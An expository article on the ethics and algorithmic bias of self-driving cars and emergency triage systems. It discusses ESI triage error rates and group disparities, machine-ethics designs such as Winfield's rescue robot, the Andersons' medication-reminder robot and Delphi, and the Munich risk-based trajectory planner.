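# Ethical decisions and algorithmic bias in self-driving cars and medical triage systems

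## What these machines decide, and what bias means

Self-driving cars and medical triage systems both make decisions that move risk from one person to another. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. A triage system sorts patients by how urgently they need care when staff cannot treat all of them at once. Researchers who study the ethics of these technologies ask whose safety or health the systems should favour when they cannot protect everyone equally. Those who study algorithmic bias ask whether the systems' mistakes harm some groups of people more than others.

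When a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, its software must decide how far to move out before passing. A wide gap protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, which adds danger for its passengers and for people coming the other way. A narrow gap does the reverse. Staying behind the cyclist is safer for nearly everyone but takes longer. Engineers can't determine the right gap from sensor data alone, because it depends on how much a little more danger for the cyclist should count against a little more danger for the passengers.

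Suppose six people are in a hospital waiting room, one bed is free, and a software tool has ranked them by their chance of getting dangerously worse. An 84-year-old man who can say only that he feels weak is ranked first. Below him is a 30-year-old woman in severe pain from a kidney stone, which is very unlikely to kill her. If the nurse follows the ranking, the woman will spend another hour in pain, but if the nurse ignores it, the man may collapse in his chair. Before either patient arrived, someone chose to have the tool rank people by danger and leave out pain.

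### Four steps

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, breaks down the driving task using the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The sensors have to detect her, the software has to recognise her as a pedestrian and predict whether she will step into the road, and the car has to slow down or stop. Hospital tools go through much the same sequence more slowly. Because a system must weigh its options before it responds, we can divide the process into four steps: sensing, predicting, comparing options, and acting or advising. Value judgements can enter at every step.

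Even sensing, which looks like the most neutral step, depends on somebody's decisions about what to measure and which categories the software will recognise. In 2018 a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. According to LaCroix, the software apparently switched between classing her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Hospital data also have gaps. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 emergency visits to one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. A usable heart rate was missing from 2.5% of all visits, but from 18.3% of the visits that ended in death or early intensive care. This is probably because nurses, rightly, don't stop to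 take a full set of readings from someone who is visibly dying. As a result, a tool that learns from such records has the least data on the patients it most needs to identify.

People choose what a system predicts. Nguyen's "critical outcome" was death in the hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. That is a sensible target for a study, but by that definition the case of the woman with the kidney stone would not count as critical. The car's designers must decide how much weight to give unlikely events, such as the cyclist swerving around a pothole just as the car draws level.

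A system applies its weights when it compares options. A driving system picks many times a second among trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each moment, and needs a rule for ranking them. A triage tool needs a threshold above which a patient counts as urgent. A lower threshold catches more of the critically ill but also flags more people who could safely have waited. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) roughly estimated this tradeoff in a review of 27 studies of triage technology. In their model, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 emergency visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are projections from assumed conditions, not counts from a real hospital. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, there are three or four more false alarms for each extra critical case caught. Most people would probably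 accept that trade in a quiet department, but in a full one every false alarm makes another patient wait longer.

The last step also requires a judgement about how much room to leave for a human to disagree. A tool can show the nurse a number, propose an urgency level, or sound an alarm she has to dismiss, and it gets harder to overrule in roughly that order.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

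Robotaxis are taxis with no driver, and nobody on board can veto a manoeuvre. LaCroix points out that human reactions would be too slow to help with a split-second choice anyway. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0, where a human does everything, to level 5, where the car can do all the driving in all conditions. A robotaxi that does all the driving, but only in chosen cities, fits level 4.

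These cars are already in regular public use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State regulators' data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

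Most hospital tools produce a score or a warning, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do with it. The best data on how common these tools are come from a US government survey, which *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. The survey covers every kind of predictive AI, so the share of hospitals that use it for triage must be smaller. Three-quarters of the hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their tools for bias, but only 57% had checked most or all of them. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 86%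 had such tools, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

Advice can still change what happens to patients. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises Taylor and colleagues' evaluation of a tool that supports nurses' triage decisions. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

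Some systems fall between the two kinds. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage phone line to all eight of its locations. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that, in a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. A nurse may well deal with many of those callers later, but software seems to sort them first, and that first sorting can be decisive for a cancer patient with a fever.

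### Triage and its two errors

*Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, from the US military's research agency, DARPA, defines triage as assessing patients quickly to determine who needs care first. DARPA has disasters and battlefields in mind, and it sponsors drones and robots that pick out casualties for medics to examine. The everyday setting for triage is the emergency department. Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, and in nearly every case a nurse judged within minutes how urgent the problem was, which clinicians call its *acuity*.

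Most US departments grade acuity with the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. Estimates of its reach run from over 70% of departments to 94%, the higher figure being the more recent. In the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse works through four questions in order:

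- **A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? If so, level 1.
- **B.** Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- **C.** How many different kinds of resource will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
- **D.** Are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% should make the nurse reconsider and perhaps move the patient up.

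For Question C, the nurse counts kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids, rather than individual items. Three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Someone with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches is rated 4, because crutches don't count. So for stable patients, the scale predicts how much work the hospital will do, which is related to how ill they are but not the same.

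A nurse under-triages a patient by rating them as less urgent than they are, and over-triages by rating them as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency*, measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals, rated on the previous version of the scale. They judged each rating by what happened afterwards. A level 3 patient who went on to need a ventilator, for example, counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as over-triaged. By that standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The standard is harsh, because it counts a rating as an error even when the nurse had good reason to worry about a patient who turned out fine.

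The 3.3% is also misleadingly low, because most visitors to an emergency department are not critically ill. About a third of those who were critically ill were assigned level 3 or a less urgent level. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies and found a lower rate, about one in five. Part of the difference is probably because they counted patients who died soon after triage or went to intensive care, while the Californian team counted urgent treatments.

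How much under-triage harms a patient depends on what else the hospital does. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) followed patients with three dangerous conditions. Under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33.3 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure medicine, and those with a tear in the aorta waited 17.6 minutes longer. For one major type of heart attack, the rating made almost no difference because the hospitals had a standing rule that nurses arrange a rapid heart tracing for anyone who might be having a heart attack.

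Over-triage harms the other patients in the queue, though this harm is harder to see. Reducing over-triage tends to increase under-triage, and vice versa, so every triage system, human or software, reflects a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

### Three things people mean by bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased when its errors tend in one direction instead of cancelling out. Triage in the Californian hospitals was biased in this sense, with nearly nine over-triaged patients for every under-triaged one. That overall tendency wrongs no particular group and may even be wise, but it becomes a problem when it differs between groups. Nguyen found that, at the same ESI levels, patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of death or early intensive care of those aged 18 to 64. At level 3 the ratio was 3.54. The same nurses assigned the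 levels to both age groups, without AI.

Unequal treatment occurs when two people who are alike in every relevant respect get different decisions because of something irrelevant, such as race. Researchers can test software for this directly with a counterfactual swap test, in which they run each case twice, changing only that detail, and measure how often the decision changes (the flip rate). They can't do this with real patients, so studies of real triage adjust statistically for whatever the records contain. In the study of 5.3 million visits, Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs, age, other illnesses, the hospital and other factors. Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients. They also had a 4.6% higher relative risk of *over*-triage, which is hard to explain if nurses simply took them less seriously. One possibility is that the measure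 of over-triage is also biased. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients, some whom the nurse rated correctly will look over-triaged in the data.

Bias can also mean unequal outcome, where one group ends up worse off even under a rule that treats everybody identically. A car that leaves the same gap beside a cyclist as beside a van treats them equally, but the cyclist is in far more danger. In Nguyen's data, which group is worse off depends on the measure. Among patients who were critically ill, nurses under-triaged 11.1% of the older group and 14.0% of the younger, so the older group did better. Per 100 visits of any kind, though, nurses missed 1.42 emergencies in the older group and 0.55 in the younger, so the older group did worse. Both results are correct because critical illness followed 12.7% of the older group's visits and only 3.9% of the younger group's, so nurses missed a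 smaller share of the older group's emergencies but more of them per visit.

For judging these systems, a useful definition of bias is a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Nurses gave 56% of the older patients a triage level of 1 or 2, against 33% of the younger. Triage exists to find people in danger, and more of the older patients were in danger, so an equal split would have been biased. Whether the remaining differences are justified depends on which error one counts, and formal fairness measures are attempts to make that choice in advance.

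### Moral ideas and the conflicts between them

Most proposals for how these systems should choose draw on four moral ideas. Maximising total benefit means picking the option with the largest sum of good effects, whoever receives them. An ethics of duties and rights forbids some ways of treating a person even if they would increase the total benefit. Giving priority to the worst off means counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone sicker or more exposed to harm. Equal treatment means giving people who are alike in the relevant respects the same decision, or at least the same chance.

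Ethical theories disagree about how a self-driving car should weigh its passengers against pedestrians. Someone who only adds up harm counts them alike, but someone who thinks in terms of rights will notice that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while the pedestrian agreed to nothing. The best-known version of this conflict is the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whom to save when not everyone can be saved. The conflict arises far more often in decisions such as whether to give a cyclist another half metre of road.

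In medicine, the sharpest conflict is between saving the most lives and distributing care fairly. When ventilators run short, giving them to the patients most likely to survive saves the most people, but it also passes over those whose health was already poor, often as a result of poverty.

Every crowded emergency department also faces a less visible conflict between the needs of the individual patient and those of everyone else waiting. The Emergency Nurses Association says a patient's triage level must reflect that patient's own risk and never the number of free beds, and it warns that colleagues do press triage nurses to downgrade people when the department is full. In 2023 it cut two questions from step B of the ESI, partly to stop nurses from considering capacity at that point. This keeps the rating tied to the patient's risk, but it doesn't free any beds. Unlike the Australian, Canadian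 and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no limit on how long a patient at each level may wait, so when five people at level 2 are waiting, someone still has to choose who is seen first.

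## Ways to program a moral choice

A nurse can choose one of five level 2 patients without explaining exactly how she weighed them, but a programmer has to specify a method, or at least a way for the computer to learn one. The field of machine ethics studies how to do this. In a top-down design, programmers write a moral principle into the software. In a bottom-up design, they collect people's verdicts on many cases and train a model to predict the verdict on a new one. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, also describes hybrids, such as roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, which treats the laws of war as fixed limits on what the robot may do. A second module can tighten those limits based on the results of the robot's actions.

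### Three methods and one hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a simple case in which a robot and a woman are both heading for a deep hole. The robot has detected the hole and can go left, go straight on, go right or stand still. A simulator predicts what each action would do to both of them, and the danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision scoring 4.

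| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her and stops her |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

Winfield and colleagues propose an explicit rule that ranks the woman's safety above the robot's. If she is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous to her, which here means going right. The rule ignores proportion, because any difference in her danger, however small, overrides the robot's own safety, so the robot would drive into the hole to spare her a bruise.

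Suppose the designers instead add the two dangers together and have the robot take the action with the lowest total. They need a weight, *w*, for how much damage to the robot counts compared with the same level of danger to the woman:

cost = danger to woman + *w* × danger to robot

The sum is 4 + 4*w* for going right and 10 for standing still, so the robot goes to her whenever *w* is below 1.5. Hardly anyone would value a robot above a person, so using the sum looks as safe as using the rule.

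The two methods can lead to different choices when the fall is uncertain. Suppose the woman has a 50% chance of walking into the hole, and damage to the robot counts half as much as danger to her (*w* = 0.5). The weighted harm is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if the robot stands still and 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 if it goes right, so it stands still. But the woman would be better off with the bump, at 4, than with a 50% chance of a fatal fall, at 5. The robot has left her in greater danger to avoid damage to itself, which the ranked rule forbids. With these numbers, this happens whenever her chance of falling is between 40% and 60%. Lowering *w* to 0.1 narrows the range to between 40% and 44%, but the range disappears only if damage to the robot counts for nothing.

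Risk formulas for driving often add weighted harms into one total, so small harms can accumulate. If a formula includes a term for delay, saving enough seconds will outweigh a small increase in danger to a cyclist. Giving danger more weight makes this trade rarer, but no finite weight rules it out.

Hard constraints do rule it out. The software deletes every forbidden action, then looks for the best one left. This can go badly wrong too. Here, a ban on running into people, which seems the most obvious constraint, deletes the only action that saves the woman. In other situations every action breaks some constraint, and the software needs a fallback. Risk is also almost never exactly zero, so a ban on endangering people would stop a self-driving car from driving at all unless the ban had a threshold. Below that threshold, the software goes back to weighing danger against time.

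### Two robots to save

Winfield started from consequences because a robot can estimate them by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows an ethics of duty or virtue (Robohub, *How ethical is your ethical robot*). His team gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine" (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models part 2*), which simulated about 30 possible moves every half second and looked ten seconds ahead. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and a second robot, which couldn't detect it, stood in for the human.

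When the rescuer was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When it had one robot to protect, it left its route and cut across the other robot's path to make it turn away, which worked in every run. The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances, in 33 runs. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

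In the failures, the two robots were in such evenly matched danger that the rescuer headed for both and reached neither in time. Because it recalculated from scratch every half second, it had no earlier decision to stick to. When it did succeed, noise had usually broken the tie. One robot would start slightly earlier or closer, and the engine would register the danger to that robot first.

A coin flip would probably have saved at least one robot in nearly every run, since the rescuer never failed when it had only one to save. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a tie-breaking rule but deliberately left it out, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering. That is a fair point, since even a coin flip takes the moral position that both robots are owed an equal chance. But any tie-break would have been better for both robots than doing nothing. Formosa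 and Ryan report that Keith Miller and two co-authors drew a different lesson, that the robot needed more capability rather than more ethics. A faster robot would have saved more, but no robot is fast enough to save both in every case, so it would still need a way to choose.

### The patient who refuses a pill

Winfield's team set the danger scores and the ranking by hand. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted to derive the ranking from the verdicts of ethicists. Their best-known case is a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or notify a doctor. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, the robot has to weigh three duties: to let the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent harm from missing it, and to respect the patient's right to decide. The Andersons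 call these *prima facie* duties, meaning each holds unless a stronger one outweighs it.

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For example, suppose a patient refuses a pill that would make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the doctor scores 0 on preventing harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on respect for her choice. Leaving her alone scores 0, −1 and +1. The program subtracts the second set from the first, which gives differences of 0, +2 and −2. Ethicists would leave her alone, so the program learns that a benefit difference of 2 is too small to justify notifying the doctor against her wishes.

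If the pill would do her a great deal of good, the benefit scores become +2 and −2, a difference of 4, and the ethicists now favor notifying the doctor. If missing the pill would harm her, they favor notifying even when the harm is modest. The program then searches for the simplest conditions that reproduce all these verdicts, a technique called inductive logic programming. On this scale, the resulting rule is that the robot should notify the doctor if the difference on harm is at least 1 or the difference on benefit is at least 3.

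*Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes a system that also accounts for timing. A doctor enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause and how many hours that would take. The scores for harm and lost benefit then rise minute by minute after the dose is due, so skipping a vital drug soon triggers a call, while skipping a mild painkiller may never trigger one.

When the robot overrides a patient's refusal, it only tells someone. The Andersons never gave it the option of forcing the patient, because they thought nobody should do that. This is in effect a hard constraint, but it is not in the learned principle, so anyone who checked only the principle would miss it.

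Comparing actions in this way can also rank options whose scores add up to the same total. In a later version, the Andersons scored six actions against seven duties. At medication time, reminding the patient scored +1 for keeping commitments, −1 for staying ready for work, −1 for doing the patient good, and zero for the other four duties. Its total was −1, the same as for recharging the battery or looking for another task, but the learned principle ranked reminding first.

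An earlier program, MedEthEx, advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It used three duties and coarse scores, so only 18 cases were possible, and 4 training examples were enough to settle the rest. From these examples it derived the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a large benefit. Formosa and Ryan note that the Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

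Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which develops such principles for any field through a dialogue with ethicists. The method needs ethicists who agree, which limits it to cases where the moral question is mostly settled. It also relies on scores that people assign. Someone has to judge whether a benefit is slight or considerable, and that judgement decides the outcome for the patient with the pill.

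The Andersons propose checking such systems with a moral version of the Turing test. As CogSci Summaries describes it, evaluators compare decisions made by a human and a machine, and the machine passes unless they pick it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the human. This standard is lenient because a test with few cases can easily miss a real difference. LaCroix objects more fundamentally to tests that score a machine against survey answers, because they measure how closely it agrees with people's opinions, not how ethical it is. Using expert opinion probably helps, but it doesn't remove the problem.

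### Learning from a crowd

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried learning from examples on a much larger scale in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks. A user types in a situation, and the model returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find people's underlying moral principles by looking for patterns in their judgements of many cases.

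Delphi matched people's verdicts on new examples from the same collection 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023 without this training. Delphi also handled changes of context that would be tedious to write as rules. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But much of the test must have been easy, because Delphi already scored 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, and the rest of the data added only about six points.

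It sometimes made mistakes that almost no person would make. It had trouble with questions like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, presumably because nobody had thought to put them in the training data. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall but about 6% for descriptions based on wealth or class, and poor and homeless people were among the worst affected. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from a confusion between the rights people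 should have and the rights they have in practice. A model trained on examples can easily learn both, and users can't tell from the number it produces which one it is using.

The researchers tried two ways to improve Delphi. Adding about 200,000 judgements on questions from its public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, roughly halved its error on human rights, to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts and checks Delphi's verdicts against written principles, such as a ban on killing. When verdicts and principles conflict, the system looks for the overall answer that fits as many of them as possible. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on deliberately difficult questions and lowered it by 2% on ordinary ones. That is probably a good trade-off for a machine that could hurt someone, and the written principles at least let people see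 where a verdict came from.

In *A word on machine ethics* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues had already audited an early version of Delphi and argued that its problems would affect any similar attempt to automate moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. Its training data also raise the question of whose judgements a machine should learn from. Some triage researchers try to match an algorithm to the values of a single medic. This avoids averaging over a crowd but makes the choice of medic very important.

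### Should anyone build moral machines?

Some ethicists think programming machines to make moral choices is a mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the fullest case in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that does its own moral reasoning, without live human input, about more than safety. They reject six reasons for building one: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public would trust them, that they would refuse to help with wrongdoing, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about morality.

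Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly argue that a machine doesn't need to reason about ethics just because it works where lives are at stake. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its assessment to a human operator who decides what to do. Engineers can also prevent harm without giving a machine ethical reasoning, as they do when they fit a sensor to stop lift doors from crushing people. If a machine is too complex for its makers to predict, they can restrict where it operates. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the word "moral" mostly misleads buyers into believing that the machine cares about them, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

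They also doubt that a machine could be a better moral reasoner than a person, since that assumes we have a standard to judge it by. Even if it could, people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. A machine that blocks wrongdoing can also make mistakes. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and needs to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser won't let the engine start.

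Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they describe three kinds of situation in which safety isn't enough. A machine may have to rescue someone it didn't endanger. It may have to divide help between people, as a robotic triage nurse would. Or safety may conflict with something else that matters, as when a patient refuses medicine. In these situations, they think the machine should weigh the moral considerations itself if there is no time or no good reason to ask a human. They also argue that the breathalyser example supports their view, because the car that strands the woman is an ordinary one that can't consider her reasons.

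Restricting where a machine operates works for software that plays board games but has serious drawbacks for cars. Robbins has since suggested giving self-driving cars their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that everyone outside the zones would still be left with human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than self-driving cars. They add that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another.

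Much of this dispute is about the term "moral agent". Formosa and Ryan would call a car a simple moral agent if it counted the pedestrians in each lane and, when it couldn't avoid a crash, swerved towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably answer that the term makes a crude formula sound wise. Winfield claims little more for his own robots. He told Elektor that they are hard-wired and, unlike people, can't choose whether to behave ethically.

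Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument on the practical question, because dropping the word "moral" doesn't remove the decision. A timer that calls the doctor after every missed dose contains no ethical reasoning, but its designer has still ranked the patient's safety above her right to refuse. The case for a moratorium is stronger against sellers who advertise robots as having a conscience than against researchers who write down a robot's priorities so that others can check them. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists that includes Susan Anderson and Winfield, disagreed about the six reasons but all considered the research worthwhile.

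## How a self-driving car divides risk among road users

Most of a self-driving car's moral choices, such as how much room to give a cyclist, come up on trips where nobody gets hurt. The same software will treat every cyclist in the city the same way. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) counts the distance a car keeps from other people as an ethical decision that companies must program in advance.

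Even a defensive move can shift danger onto someone else. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a car that has stopped at a junction to let children cross when it detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The crash would damage the car and perhaps give its passenger whiplash. The car's programmers designed it to avoid such crashes when it safely can, so it turns right, and the truck hits the children. The program works as intended, but its designers considered only the danger to the car.

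Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* for a single risk-based method that covers all driving. A car often can't detect an emergency in advance, so an ethical rule for emergencies alone might switch on too late. The trolley problem is also a poor model for most driving, because its deaths are certain, there are only two options, and often nobody knows how the people came to be on the tracks. A car has to work with probabilities and can choose from a continuous range of paths.

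### From collision probability to cost

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner at the Technical University of Munich that divides risk among road users. At each time step, it generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sets aside those that are too dangerous, ranks the rest with a cost function, and starts driving the one with the lowest cost.

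The risk to a person is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the harm it would do, *H*. To get *p*, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path, and the planner calculates how likely it is that the car and the other person will be in the same place. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

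Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which the two run into each other, and the fraction is A's share of the jolt. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits the back of a cyclist who is riding at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with her bike. Her velocity changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s.

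An S-shaped curve then converts the jolt into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub>))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles, so that *H* matches the probability of at least one serious injury. The last constant depends on the point of impact. They deliberately left out property damage, age and gender, and declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

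Before comparing trajectories, the planner applies a cap on risk, called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. Below the cap, the planner weighs risk against speed and comfort. If every trajectory exceeds the cap, it considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't say where the cap should be. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but think self-driving cars will have to be significantly safer than that before most people accept them.

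### Two trajectories, two answers

The part of the cost function that deals with risk combines four principles:

risk cost = *w*<sub>B</sub> × average risk + *w*<sub>E</sub> × average difference between people's risks + *w*<sub>M</sub> × (worst possible harm)<sup>*γ*</sup> − a discount for responsibility

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. Suppose the car can choose between two trajectories, with risks set far higher than on any real trip to keep the arithmetic simple:

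| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

A planner that minimizes total risk would choose A. One that minimizes the highest risk any person faces would choose B, where nobody faces more than 0.04. B also divides the risk more equally, but it doubles the passenger's risk and triples the pedestrian's to cut the cyclist's by a third. A planner that counted only average risk and equality would choose B whenever the weight on equality was more than a quarter of the weight on average risk. Equality isn't enough by itself, because a trajectory that put a risk of 0.06 on all three people would be perfectly equal but leave nobody better off than under A.

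Unlike the table, Geisslinger and colleagues define protection of the worst off using the worst injury anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is. They trace this definition to Rawls's theory of justice. Suppose the cyclist's 0.06 on A is a 12% chance of a crash with harm 0.5, and her 0.04 on B is a 5% chance of a faster crash with harm 0.8. If nobody else could be hurt as badly, their term favours A, even though B puts her at lower risk. Harms of 0.5 and 0.8 are also many times larger than average risks of 0.03 and 0.037, so with equal weights this term could easily decide the outcome. The exponent *γ*, which is at least 1, shrinks the term, so the choice of *γ* has as much influence as the choice of weights.

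The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger. If the cyclist has run a red light and the planner counts only half her risk, average risk falls to 0.02 on A and 0.03 on B. If the planner also ignores the worst-harm term and gives equality 0.3 times the weight of average risk, it chooses A, whereas it would have chosen B for a law-abiding cyclist. This raises her actual risk from 0.04 to 0.06.

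The planner gives less weight to the risk of road users it holds responsible for a possible collision, partly to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. It works out where each road user could legally and physically go, and holds people responsible for collisions outside that area. It also gives motorists a small share of responsibility because of their vehicles' mass. The discount must stay below 100%, so that everyone's risk still counts. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. A large discount would be hard to justify with so little information.

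The team compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some written to be dangerous. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, a standard one ignored risk, and an ethical one gave all its principles equal weight. Since most risks were close to zero, the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced more risk than the people in the car.

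The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The team left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The university said it had so far validated the algorithm only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

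Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights but are open to giving users some choice. Their 2021 article describes two opposing proposals. Contissa and colleagues would give each owner an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with higher insurance premiums for more egoist settings. Gogoll and Müller argue for one mandatory setting because they think it would be in everyone's interest. A mandatory setting seems better for everyday driving, because a cyclist has no say in how a car's owner sets the knob.

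### Risk from the other driver's seat

A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead may have calculated that it has plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know this and may be startled into braking or swerving. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should estimate risk from each road user's perspective, including how well that person can predict what the car will do. They criticise the Munich planner for using only the car's perspective and for ignoring differences in how badly each party would be hurt. The second criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values.

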